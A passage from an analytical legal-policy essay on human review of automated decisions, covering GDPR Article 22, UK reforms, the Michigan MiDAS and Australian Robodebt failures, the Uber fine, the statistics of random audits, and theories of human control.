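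The draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) applies similar criteria to every decision and requires the human to act before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks do not count, because no human takes part in the unchecked decisions. Organisations should also record what the human did. UK law now allows most fully automated decisions if safeguards are in place, so an employer that finds human review too expensive can instead acknowledge that its decisions are fully automated.

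These tests are good at identifying human review that is only a formality, such as when a prison officer passes on a prediction he has no power to change. There is much less evidence that passing the tests improves decisions. American judges have full authority to ignore risk scores and have often used it badly. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Reviewers need authority and competence to correct a program, but a legislature should not assume that these are enough.

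The case for limiting caseloads rests mainly on arithmetic. The AEPD gives the example of someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which would mean reading 21 pages a minute. That is clearly impossible. A statute could set a maximum number of files per day, or a court could publish the average time its officers spend on each file. A limit makes careful review possible, but an officer who has twenty minutes for a file may still use them to look for reasons to agree.

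Making the human decide first has better experimental support. The officer reads the file and records a provisional answer before seeing the program's. If the two differ, she chooses between them and gives a reason. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, cites two experimental studies in which prompting people to commit to an answer first improved their work with an algorithm. Under the AAA's procedure, by contrast, the arbitrator gets the AI's analysis of the issues before writing anything. Deciding first saves no time, because the human does the whole job and the program only provides a second opinion. That is acceptable for a prison sentence, but it defeats the purpose of automating late fees.

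Authorities can also measure how often humans override the program, as Canada proposed. Some official guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that nobody is really deciding. But the override rate alone can mislead. Suppose a program gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. One officer overrides 50 decisions roughly at random, correcting two or three errors and creating about 47. Another overrides 30 decisions, all of them wrong. The first officer has the higher override rate but does far more harm. To tell them apart, a court could mix in test files whose correct answers it already knows, some with an error in the draft, and count how many errors each officer finds and how many correct drafts she makes wrong.

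The rules for overriding also matter. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for some overrides, which discourages careless ones but also makes agreeing easier than overriding. Asking officers for a sentence of reasons whichever way they decide would be more balanced.

Green would go further and put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, the agency would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get approval after public review. These requirements would not help someone whose case goes wrong under an approved system, so they complement human involvement in individual cases but cannot fully replace it.

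### Where a human in every case is worth the cost

Requiring a human to take part is most valuable when a correction would come too late. A court can refund Ben's 900 euros, but it cannot give a prisoner back six months or undo a child's removal from her family. People facing deportation or compulsory psychiatric treatment may also be unable to ask for a review. These decisions are far rarer than tax assessments or payment claims, so a state can have someone consider each one properly.

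The human can also contribute something in these cases. A judge who talks to the parents may learn that the grandmother has moved in, which no database records. To do this, she has to hear the people concerned and form her own view before she sees a recommendation, so signing a draft would not be enough. Likewise, if Ben objects and the trial depends on whether to believe him or Anna about the floor, a judge who has listened to both has her own basis for disagreeing with a program.

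An officer who had to approve Anna's original payment order would have no such basis. She would see the same form as the program and could catch little except mistakes that a better program would also catch. The same would be largely true if she had to approve the attachment and saw only the enforcement order. She could protect Ben's partner only if the bank first told her that the account had a second holder and she had the time and power to ask whose money was in it.

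## Human review only when the person affected asks for it

Optional human review is appealing because, if a court officer could add little by reading Anna's form, the court might as well wait to see whether Ben disputes it. Requests for human intervention are central to European data protection law, but not everyone has the same right to make one.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU read this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. The prohibition doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

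Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that only two of the three exceptions, contract and consent, expressly let the person contest the decision with a human. Where a law authorises the decision, Article 22 requires that law to contain "suitable measures" to protect the person, without naming any. For such decisions, only a non-binding recital mentions human intervention.

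This is an odd result for third parties, because the people with the least choice about the process depend most on their legislature. A customer who signed up with an online bank has an express right to human review, while a taxpayer who never agreed to anything has only what the national statute offers. National law often does provide human review, as in Finland, where it is free.

Ben's partner is in an even weaker position. The attachment is a decision about Ben's debt, so the partner would have to argue that it also affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing 300 euros might be enough for someone with little money, but that is far from certain.

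### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced its version of Article 22, which had prohibited fully automated decisions with some exceptions. The four new articles permit these decisions with safeguards. Article 22A defines the decisions covered, 22B restricts the use of sensitive data such as health records, 22C sets out the safeguards, and 22D lets ministers adjust the rules by regulation.

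As safeguards, the organisation must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Apart from the limits on sensitive data, the main restriction in the ICO's draft guidance is that an organisation may not automate decisions on the basis of a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose that Parliament has approved in advance. It may rely on an ordinary legitimate interest if that outweighs the person's own interests. A British company can therefore automate a decision about someone who has neither consented nor signed a contract. Mills & Reeve note that EU law does not offer legitimate interest as a basis for automated decisions.

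That weakens protection before the decision. After the decision, British law protects third parties better in one respect, because the right to human review applies whichever legal basis the organisation uses, including a statute. The ICO counts tax liabilities and penalties among the decisions with legal effects.

The ICO also describes a bank where a program sets credit limits and a human reviews a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO classes these decisions as fully automated.

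The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) sets parallel rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies. These bodies may withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, for instance if telling a suspect about a decision would prejudice an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. It is sensible to give human review to anyone who has no opportunity to ask for it, and this principle could apply well beyond policing. The Act also lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could make the duty easier to meet.

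### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would set out when organisations may automate decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It would also loosen the contract exception by letting a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision, as explained in a recital of the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026).

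Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objected in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could then justify automation simply by building its business around it. Her objection is fair, but the strict reading would leave very little of the contract exception, because it rules the exception out whenever a human could make the decision, and humans can make almost any decision a program can.

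The member states' first draft, in February 2026, dropped the Commission's plan, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* and the German news site netzpolitik.org in *Datenschutz-Reform*. A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) seems to be a compromise. Its recital again refers to a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but still lets a company automate a decision that a human could have made.

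The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the position on the definition of personal data, research, AI training and cookies, but does not mention Article 22. The Council may therefore have left the article unchanged or adopted the modest clarification from May, but it is unlikely to have adopted the Commission's full rewrite. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has its own position, which should be in February, according to netzpolitik.org's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The existing Article 22 applies until a text agreed by both institutions takes effect.

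The dispute in Brussels is mainly about contracts, so its outcome matters less for third parties than it might seem. Ben, for example, has no contract with the court that ordered him to pay.

### Complaints to online platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform may let a program decide alone to remove a post or suspend an account. Article 20 then gives the user at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are generally exempt from these complaint requirements.

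The rule stops a platform from answering a complaint about one program's decision with the output of another program. It also helps some people outside the dispute between the platform and the author of a post. For example, a woman who reports a defamatory post about herself can complain if the platform leaves it up.

However, "supervision" is a weaker word than "decision". One employee watching over thousands of automated replies might count as supervision. The complainant would then be no better off than Ben is with a clerk who approves 400 orders an hour.

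### Why waiting for a request makes sense

The argument for optional involvement is mostly about where human time does the most good:

1. People usually know things about their own case that an official reading the file does not.
2. Those who know that a decision is wrong have a reason to object, and most of the others do not.
3. If humans review only the contested cases, they will therefore find many more errors per hour.
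4. A right to review on request can protect everyone at a small part of the cost of reviewing every case.

Suppose that a program makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5,000 of them wrong. If 40% of the people it wronged ask for a review, and 3% of the others do, reviewers receive 4,850 files. Of these, 2,000 (41%) contain an error, compared with 5% of all files. At twenty minutes each, the work takes about 1,600 hours, compared with 33,000 for reviewing every decision. Reviewers are also less likely to lose concentration when errors are this common.

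The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If only 8% of the people wronged by the program object, a human reviews 400 errors and the other 4,600 stand. For the argument to work, people have to learn of the decision in time, understand it well enough to see what is wrong, have the means to object, and avoid serious harm before anyone reviews the case. Ben can meet all these conditions if he is at home, reads German and has time that week. Two large public systems provide evidence on whether far less fortunate people can meet them.

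### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. It compared what people said when claiming unemployment benefits with what employers reported, and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. Some false alarms arose because it could spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over all the weeks. Someone who worked in April, lost the job and claimed benefits in June would then seem to have hidden a wage in June.

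In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described what claimants alleged happened next. MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The questionnaire did not explain what had aroused suspicion. If the person did not answer within ten days, the system found fraud by default, without any staff member looking at the case.

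The person then had 30 days to appeal. The agency could demand the benefits back with interest, plus a penalty of four times the amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of more than $5,000. It could collect by taking part of the person's wages or their tax refund.

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings that it had made up to August 2015:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
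|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

An earlier review of 22,427 computer-only findings had put the error rate even higher, at 93%.

Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate, which is some evidence that it helped. But the agency had not assigned cases to humans at random, so staff may have received easier ones. Even with people taking part, 44% of fraud findings were wrong, which is still a poor record. An employee who saw the same mismatched figures as the program, and no reply from the claimant, had little information to correct it with.

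Under the default rule, people could easily fail to contest a finding. Many of those affected had found work and no longer logged into the online accounts where the agency sent its messages. Some first learned of the fraud finding when their tax refund did not arrive. The system treated people who had never seen the questionnaire the same as those who had read it and not replied.

Individual appeals did not stop the system. Claimants, the United Auto Workers union and a legal centre sued in federal court in April 2015, and by that September the agency had stopped making findings by computer alone. It agreed to review the old cases as part of a settlement, and had refunded about 21 million dollars by August 2017. The review covered cases whether or not anyone had objected, so it could reach people who had missed their deadlines years before. In 2022, after Michigan's Supreme Court allowed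 claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, the state agreed to pay another 20 million dollars.

### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake on a larger scale with its Robodebt scheme. Welfare recipients reported their earnings every two weeks, and the size of each payment depended on that fortnight's income. From 2015, in a pilot and then nationally, the government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If someone could not or did not explain a difference, the program divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

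A student might have earned 1,200 dollars a fortnight for half the year, 15,600 in all, and received benefits in the other half, when she earned nothing. Even if she reported everything correctly, averaging would give her an income of 600 dollars in every fortnight, so she would appear to owe money for each of the 13 in which she had received benefits.

Officials had previously investigated such a mismatch, usually by asking the employer for pay records. Under the new scheme, the recipient had to find those records, sometimes for jobs held years earlier with firms that had since closed. Because officials no longer did that work, the department could raise the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

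When Australia's Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million from about 381,000 of them (88%). That share is a better indication than the number of appeals of how little the chance to object achieved, since most people paid at least part of a debt that had no legal basis.

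No single error rate can be compared with Michigan's. Every debt that rested only on averaging was unlawful, because an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Some recipients may still have owed something, but the department had never established how much. Early on, the government acknowledged that about a fifth of people sent a first letter turned out to owe nothing after explaining the difference.

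A few people contested their debts and won. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, held in five cases that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a court, but the government did not appeal, and it did not apply the decisions to anyone else. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not rely on them. In 2019, after a nurse named Madeleine Masterton sued, the government dropped its claim against her, which ended the case before a judge could rule.

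Deanna Amato's case finally stopped the practice. Letters about her supposed debt had gone to an old address, and she learned of it when the government took her tax refund. She sued in the Federal Court with help from a public legal aid body. Shortly before conceding in November 2019 that her debt was invalid, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averages alone. It promised refunds in 2020 and settled the class action for 112 million dollars. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another 475 million.

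Robodebt poses a bigger problem for optional human review than MiDAS does. MiDAS, the Michigan system, mostly failed people who had not replied. In Australia, review worked as intended for the people who reached the tribunal, but a successful objection corrected one debt and left the rule that had produced it in place. The scheme therefore ran for more than two years after Carney's first ruling.

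### The Uber fine

Uber's drivers had agreed to the company's terms, so they were not third parties in the sense used here, but they too had to object after they had been harmed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, summarized the Dutch authority's decision against Uber in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. According to that summary, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts if it suspected fraud or if customer ratings were too low, and permanently if ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked.

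The Dutch authority found that this violated Article 22, and that Uber had also told drivers too little about the automation. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French regulator that had received the original complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". According to the EDPB, the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since ended the violations. Mills & Reeve calculated that the fine came to almost 2% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025.

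Uber has appealed, and no court has ruled yet. According to a news report carried by Euronext, the company denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says suspensions for suspected fraud are usually brief. Whether it automated permanent deactivations is therefore unresolved. It appears to contest less strongly that it automated temporary suspensions, which can cost a driver the week's rent even when they are brief.

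In *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, Biçer (2026) also cites a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS that drivers had lacked adequate opportunities to challenge the decisions. Uber says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can object. The case resulted from a complaint that a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed in 2020 on behalf of 171 French drivers as a group. The fine came six years later and goes to the Dutch state, not to the drivers.

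### Who objects

These are failures, and it would be unfair to judge every right of review by them. But in more ordinary procedures, too, the people who object seem to be few and not a random sample.

According to a 2020 report by the Pew Charitable Trusts, more than 70% of debt collection lawsuits in American courts with available data ended in a default judgment, usually because the defendant had not responded. Many surely owed the money, but few people sued over a debt have a lawyer to tell them whether the claim is correct.

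Private health insurers in the US Medicare programme are a more revealing comparison, although their refusals are not binding decisions and humans make many of them. KFF, a health research organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of refusals to approve a treatment in 2023, and that insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80% of those. Stronger cases are more likely to go to appeal, so it doesn't follow that 80% of all refusals were wrong. But even if only a fifth of the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong, appeals would correct about 96 of every 1,000 refusals and leave about 176 mistakes in place.

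Objections can even make a system less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, the assessor used statistical models to estimate home values for property tax. In 2017, the *Chicago Tribune* found that the estimates were too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. Owners in wealthier areas appealed more often, and the appeals widened the gap. Because local bodies there decide in advance how much tax to raise, a reduction for one owner also adds to the bills of everyone else, who had no part in the appeal.

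There is thus some support for Huq's expectation that wealth and education would be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. This is a reason not to rely on requests alone, but it doesn't show that a right to request review is worthless. Abolishing the appeals in Cook County would have left its poorer owners with the same inflated valuations.

### Suspending enforcement

The simplest way to prevent harm before review is to delay enforcement until the review is over. If Ben objects in time, Anna can't collect until a judge has decided, so an incorrect order only causes him some worry and the trouble of mailing an objection. A Michigan worker whose wages the agency was already taking had to win quickly to limit the harm.

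American constitutional law has a useful test for when a state must hold a hearing before it acts. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stops welfare payments, because someone with no other income may have nothing to live on during the dispute. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it did not require one before the government stops disability benefits. The court weighed what the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to go wrong, how much another safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the state. Under this test, MiDAS would clearly have to wait for a hearing, because its error rate was 85% and it multiplied people's debts by five, whereas a library could charge a ten-euro late fee immediately.

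Creditors can fairly reply that automatic suspension rewards people who object only to gain time. Interest on the debt reduces that incentive. If Ben might empty his account in the meantime, a court could freeze the 900 euros without paying them out, as long as it leaves him enough to live on.

Suspension after an objection doesn't help people like Amato, who learn of a debt only when an authority takes their money. For them, the first seizure has to count as the notice. The authority could hold the money for a month before treating it as its own, much as a German bank must wait before paying out from a joint account. Ben's partner would need the same pause, with a right to object as well as to move a share of the money.

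### Notice and cost

A notice is useful only if it arrives and the recipient can act on it. It should state in ordinary language that a program made the decision, what information it used, what happens if the person does nothing, and how to object. The Michigan worker was asked about having intentionally lied, a question that gave them nothing to check. One sentence would have been enough: "Your employer reported 6,000 dollars for April to June, and we assumed that you earned it evenly." Most people could see at once what was wrong with that assumption.

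The European order for payment does this part well. The court must send Ben the order together with a form for opposing the claim, and as in the German procedure, he does not have to give reasons. Sending the same words to an online account he last opened two years ago would be much worse. Authorities should also treat a low response rate as a warning that their letters may not be arriving. If nine in ten people ignore an accusation of fraud that could cost them thousands, they are probably not all guilty.

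Fees deter people more than legislators tend to expect. In 2013, the UK introduced fees of up to 1,200 pounds for employment tribunal claims, partly to discourage weak ones. The number of claims fell by about two thirds over the long term. In *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the Supreme Court found the fees unlawful because they prevented access to justice. It also noted that the share of successful claims had not risen and, if anything, had fallen slightly, so the fees had deterred good claims as well as weak ones.

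A review that corrects a program's error should therefore be free, at least at the first stage. Nearly everyone may then object, especially now that an AI model can write the objection in seconds, and an authority that has to read every file loses the savings it hoped for. But a reviewer can deal with baseless objections quickly, and if most objections are justified, the program was not fit to decide alone.

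### Who has to prove what

In both the German payment order and Robodebt, a program makes a claim that nobody has checked, and the recipient can object. They differ in who has to prove their case after an objection. If Ben objects, Anna has to prove in court that he ordered a table and owes her 900 euros, just as she would have without the program. Robodebt's recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money, using payslips that their former employers were much better able to supply.

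Human review only on request is defensible when an objection puts the person back in the position they would have been in without the program. Whoever relies on the automated decision should then have to prove it from scratch, and the program's output should not count as evidence that it is correct. For example, an authority that claims a debt but can't prove it should lose, even if the person has kept no records.

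This has limits, because some facts are known only to the person concerned. A benefits office can't easily prove that a claimant has no cash income, so it may ask the claimant to cooperate and may draw conclusions from a refusal. It should not draw the same conclusions from an unanswered letter, because the claimant may not have known of the question.

Carney's rulings suggest that the law should impose one more duty. When a reviewer finds that a program's method is wrong, not just its result in one case, the authority should have to either appeal or correct every decision made by that method. Otherwise, it can profit by giving way to each person who complains and continuing to collect from everyone else, as happened for several years.

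## Occasional human involvement: sampling, triggers and a standing power to intervene

A duty to correct every decision that a faulty method produced helps only if someone discovers the fault. In Michigan and Australia, the authorities changed their practice only after people sued. Under occasional involvement, officials look for faults without waiting for anyone to object.

Most people bound by the program will then never have a human look at their case, so this may seem the weakest of the three human roles. Its defenders can argue as follows:

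1. Someone who examines a few cases properly finds faults that someone who glances at every case misses.
2. If chance determines which cases those are, they show how the program treats everyone, including people who never complain.
3. Whoever can find and correct a program's faults controls it, even in the cases she never touches.
4. Humans can therefore control a program's decisions, and answer for them, without taking part in most of them.

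### Three ways to choose the cases

German income tax law combines three ways of choosing cases for human review. A risk management system sorts the returns, and a program can assess those that raise no concern. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code requires the system to pick enough returns at random for officials to examine in full. Officials must also check every return the system flags, and they must be able to select any other return for review.

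According to *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the audit office of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), officials who examine a randomly chosen tax return must look beyond the system's own flags. An official who checked only the flags would never learn what the system had failed to flag. From the 2018 tax year, the state's tax administration lowered the share of returns chosen at random from 3% to 2%, the level in the other German states.

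In the United States, state reviewers check decisions in the food assistance program, SNAP, most of which are made by caseworkers. Every month they draw a random sample of households and work out what each should have received. They also sample refusals, and federal reviewers recheck some of the cases. In the 2024 fiscal year, overpayments and underpayments together came to about 10.9% of benefits. States with high error rates can owe the federal government money, which gives them a reason to find few errors. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle allegations that they had biased their reviews. The body that runs a program should therefore not be the only one to audit it.

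A standing power lets an official take over any case, even if no random draw or trigger has selected it. In England, the minister responsible for planning can "call in" an application and decide it instead of the local council, but very rarely does. The US Supreme Court can also choose its cases, but only from those it is asked to hear. It receives roughly 4,000 petitions a year and hears about 60 cases. Under its rules, it rarely takes a case just because a lower court misapplied a correctly stated rule. It chooses cases mainly to settle questions that affect other people, so it probably won't help a litigant who suffered an ordinary mistake. That is easier to accept for a litigant who has already been before human judges than for Ben, who has not.

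### What 300 random checks can find

Suppose a court's program makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong. An officer checks 300 of them at random and recognises every error she sees. Each file has a 99% chance of being correct, so the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.99^300, or about 5%. She therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. In general, if the error rate is p and she checks n files, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

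That is a very good result for so little work, but the sample will contain only about three of the 1,000 errors. The other 997 people are no better off unless somebody works out what went wrong in those three cases and looks for similar ones.

Rarer errors are much harder to find. If the program makes an error in one case in 1,000, the officer's chance of finding one in 300 files falls to about 26%, and she would need to check about 3,000 files to get back to 95%. A sample of 300 files with no errors is therefore good evidence only that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean hundreds of wrong decisions.

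The number of files sampled matters more than the percentage. In a tax office with 100,000 returns, a 3% sample has a 95% chance of including a fault that affects one return in 1,000, and a 2% sample has an 86% chance. In an office with 5,000 returns, a 2% sample contains only 100 files and would miss a fault that affects 1% of returns more than a third of the time. Offices that use the same program should pool their samples.

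An officer who knows where to look can find errors with fewer checks. Suppose that 500 of the cases involve tenants with handwritten rent receipts, and that the program wrongly rejects the receipts of 100 of them. That is one error per 1,000 decisions overall, so a random sample of 300 files would probably miss the problem. A sample of 15 files from those tenants alone would have a 96% chance of including an error. But somebody has to think of checking handwritten receipts first, so a court also needs a random sample to look for faults that nobody expected.

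The officer should also do many more checks in the weeks after each change to the program. If she spreads her 300 checks evenly over the year, she opens 25 files a month. At that rate, she will take about four months, on average, to find a new fault that affects 1% of decisions. About 33,000 people will have received decisions by then.

All of this assumes that she can recognise an error. She would learn almost nothing from rereading Anna's form. She would have to ask Ben whether he received the letter, understood it and ordered a table, and ask Anna for the invoice. A court couldn't do this in every case, but it could do it in 300. It could also use the results to estimate what share of German enforcement orders are for invented debts. If it found six in 300, the true share would probably be between 1% and 4%. Even 2% would mean about 4,500 people a year in Baden-Württemberg alone.

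### Comparing the three roles

The table compares the human roles for the same 100,000 decisions and 1,000 errors. The times and detection rates are assumptions. Reviewers find a smaller share of the errors when they read every file, because 99 in 100 are correct and attention fades.

| Human role | Assumptions | Hours of work | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful approval of every case | 20 minutes a file; finds 60% of errors | 33,300 | 600 |
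| Quick approval of every case | One minute a file; finds 10% | 1,700 | 100 |
| Review on request | 40% of those wronged object, and 3% of the others; 20 minutes a file; finds 80% | 1,100 | 320 |
| Review on request, few objections | As above, but only 8% of those wronged object | 1,000 | 64 |
| Referral of the 10,000 least certain cases | These contain 550 of the errors; 20 minutes a file; finds 80% | 3,300 | 440 |
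| Random audit of 300 cases | One hour a file; finds 90% | 300 | 3 |

On these figures, careful approval corrects the most errors, but it takes about twenty full-time judges. Quick approval is a poor use of time, since review on request corrects three times as many errors in fewer hours if enough people object. The random audit takes very little time but, on its own, does almost nothing for the people the program has wronged.

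The table leaves out Huq's objection that reviewers also add mistakes. If they wrongly changed 1% of the correct decisions they saw, careful approval of every case would add 990 errors and correct 600, so the court would make fewer errors without it. Review on request would add about 30 errors and the audit about three.

### When one error reopens the batch

A random audit is far more useful if the court has to follow up what it finds. Suppose the program's treatment of handwritten receipts caused 600 of the 1,000 errors, and the other 400 are unrelated. The audit of 300 cases has about an 80% chance of detecting at least one of the 600. Once an officer has traced the cause, the court searches its records, finds 5,000 decisions that involved such receipts, and reviews each for twenty minutes. At the same detection rate as before, it corrects 480 errors.

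This corrects about 390 errors on average in about 1,640 hours, allowing for the one time in five when the audit misses the fault. Quick approval takes slightly longer and corrects only 100. However, the officer needs to recognise a pattern, and she might see only one or two rejected receipts in a year. A single one may look like an accident, so she should be able to order a further sample whenever an error could have a common cause.

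Review on request would benefit from the same duty. If 40% of the wronged tenants objected, reviewers would identify about 190 errors with the same cause and would almost certainly notice the pattern. Australia's welfare tribunal identified Robodebt's flaw without an audit, but the government left the other debts in place. A random audit works better when the people affected don't object. If none of the 600 tenants objected, review on request would not find the problem with the receipts, but the audit would still have an 80% chance of finding it.

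Reopening thousands of decisions is easiest when the state took the money, because it can pay it back. It is harder when the money went to someone like Anna, who relied on a final order and may have spent it. If her claim was false, she has no good reason to keep the 900 euros. But if the court made a mistake she could not have known about, it seems fairer for the state to compensate Ben than to pursue her years later.

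A court or legislature must also decide whether to review each case or cancel all the decisions at once. British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran post offices, many of them on evidence from Horizon, an unreliable accounting system. Individual appeals were very slow. In May 2024, Parliament quashed all the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met certain criteria, without examining each one. The government accepted that this would clear some guilty people. That is acceptable when a conviction rests on unreliable evidence. But in 5,000 rent disputes, the court should look at the files, because cancelling each decision would also affect a landlord.

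### Cases in which the program is unsure

Referral by uncertainty sends a human the cases in which the program is least confident. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine how British law would treat this method. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If a model gives one of two outcomes a probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when the model gives either outcome a probability of 100% and 1 when it gives each 50%. An authority sets a threshold and refers every case above it to a person. A threshold of 0.72, for example, would refer every case in which p is between about 20% and 80%.

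The person can then receive the case in two ways. Under selective abstention, the person decides without seeing the system's prediction, so an uncertain prediction can't sway them. Under selective friction, the person sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain, and can still use whatever information it contains.

Sargeant and colleagues object to abstention because models tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in their training data. Two loan applicants with similar finances may get different procedures because the lender has less data on people like one of them. The applicant referred to a loan officer waits longer and depends on that officer's habits. If the difference follows race or sex, a rule that looks neutral may be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. The lender would have to show that the rule was a proportionate way to reduce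 wrong decisions, even though it could have recalibrated the model, set separate thresholds for different groups, or used friction. Sargeant and colleagues consider friction legally safer but leave open whether it leads to better decisions. With friction, a loan officer who sees a favourable prediction with a yellow flag may take the flag as a reason to refuse.

Their argument treats a human decision as a burden, while many people would regard it as a protection, and it can be either. A wheelchair user whose rent is above the ceiling gains if unusual cases go to an official who can find the rent reasonable. A small trader with irregular income may get only a month's delay and a suspicious official. An authority can find out whether referral helps or harms people by comparing their waiting times and outcomes with those of a random group of similar people it did not refer. British public bodies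 have a duty to look for such effects. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached its equality duty by not investigating whether its facial recognition software was biased, even though nobody had proved that it was.

A more serious weakness is that a program can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. If it has learned to disregard handwritten receipts, it may estimate only a 2% chance that a tenant who holds one has paid. The entropy is then only 0.14, so none of the usual thresholds would refer the case to a human. Models can also be accurate overall and still give unreliable probabilities, particularly for small groups.

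Even a program whose certainty ratings are perfectly accurate makes many of its mistakes in cases it rates as certain, because there are so many such cases. In the table, the 10,000 least certain cases contain 550 errors, an error rate of 5.5%. The other 90,000 have an error rate of only 0.5%, but that still means wrong decisions for 450 people. Referring uncertain cases finds individual errors more efficiently than a random audit does, but the court needs the random audit to learn about errors in the cases the program rates as certain.

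A trigger can also depend on what is at stake. A court might send every claim above 5,000 euros to an officer. That threshold is easy to publish and hard to dispute, but it measures the stakes by the size of the claim rather than its effect on the person. Ben may be able to afford to lose 900 euros, while a pensioner with 1,000 euros in the bank may not. A better trigger for an attachment would depend on how much money it leaves in the account and whether the account has another holder.

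### Control over cases that nobody touches

In *Three Mistakes about Doing Good (and Bad)* (2018), the philosopher Philip Pettit offers the best defence of the third premise, that someone can control a decision without taking part in it. He distinguishes controlling a result from producing it. A heating system controls a building's temperature because it would keep the rooms warm in almost any weather. Similarly, a cowboy driving cattle to the railway controls the herd even while it moves the right way by itself, because he would ride in if an animal strayed. His control may be "wholly virtual", meaning that it depends on what he would do if needed and not on anything he does.

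In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, Pettit (2000) describes a ball rolling in a straight line between posts. The posts may never touch the ball, and they don't explain why it is rolling straight now, but they do explain why it would keep rolling straight if something pushed it. Similarly, if officers stand ready to correct a program, the accuracy of its decisions is not just luck, even when no officer intervenes.

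The comparison is persuasive, but the cowboy can see the whole herd and tell at once which animal has strayed, whereas a court officer sees no difference between a wrong payment order and a right one. An officer who may take over any of 100,000 cases but receives no information about them will never have a reason to use that power, so she does not control the orders.

Virtual control therefore needs something to alert the person who holds it. Pettit proposed "alarm bells" to explain how people who mostly act from habit still notice when a habit is about to do them serious harm. The signals he lists would also suit a court. People may notice that a situation is unusual or that similar ones have gone badly before. A court could likewise send an officer cases of a rare type and of types in which earlier audits found errors. People may also notice that others in their position do better, or that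 their own behaviour has drifted while their circumstances stayed the same. Similarly, a court could alert the officer when similar people get different results, or when the share of rejected defences jumps from 20% to 30% in a month without any change in the cases.

A second difference, which is harder to remove, is that the cowboy controls where every animal ends up, because he brings back each one that strays. An officer who samples 300 cases controls the program's error rate, but not the outcome for the tenant whose file nobody opened. The third premise is therefore true of the system but false of many individual decisions. Defenders of sampling can say that humans control the program that decided Ben's case, but not that a human controlled the decision.

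### Meaningful human control

A related account comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where people worried that nobody would be responsible for a machine's killings. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances (tracking), and at least one person who designs or uses it must properly understand what it does and be able to take moral responsibility for it (tracing).

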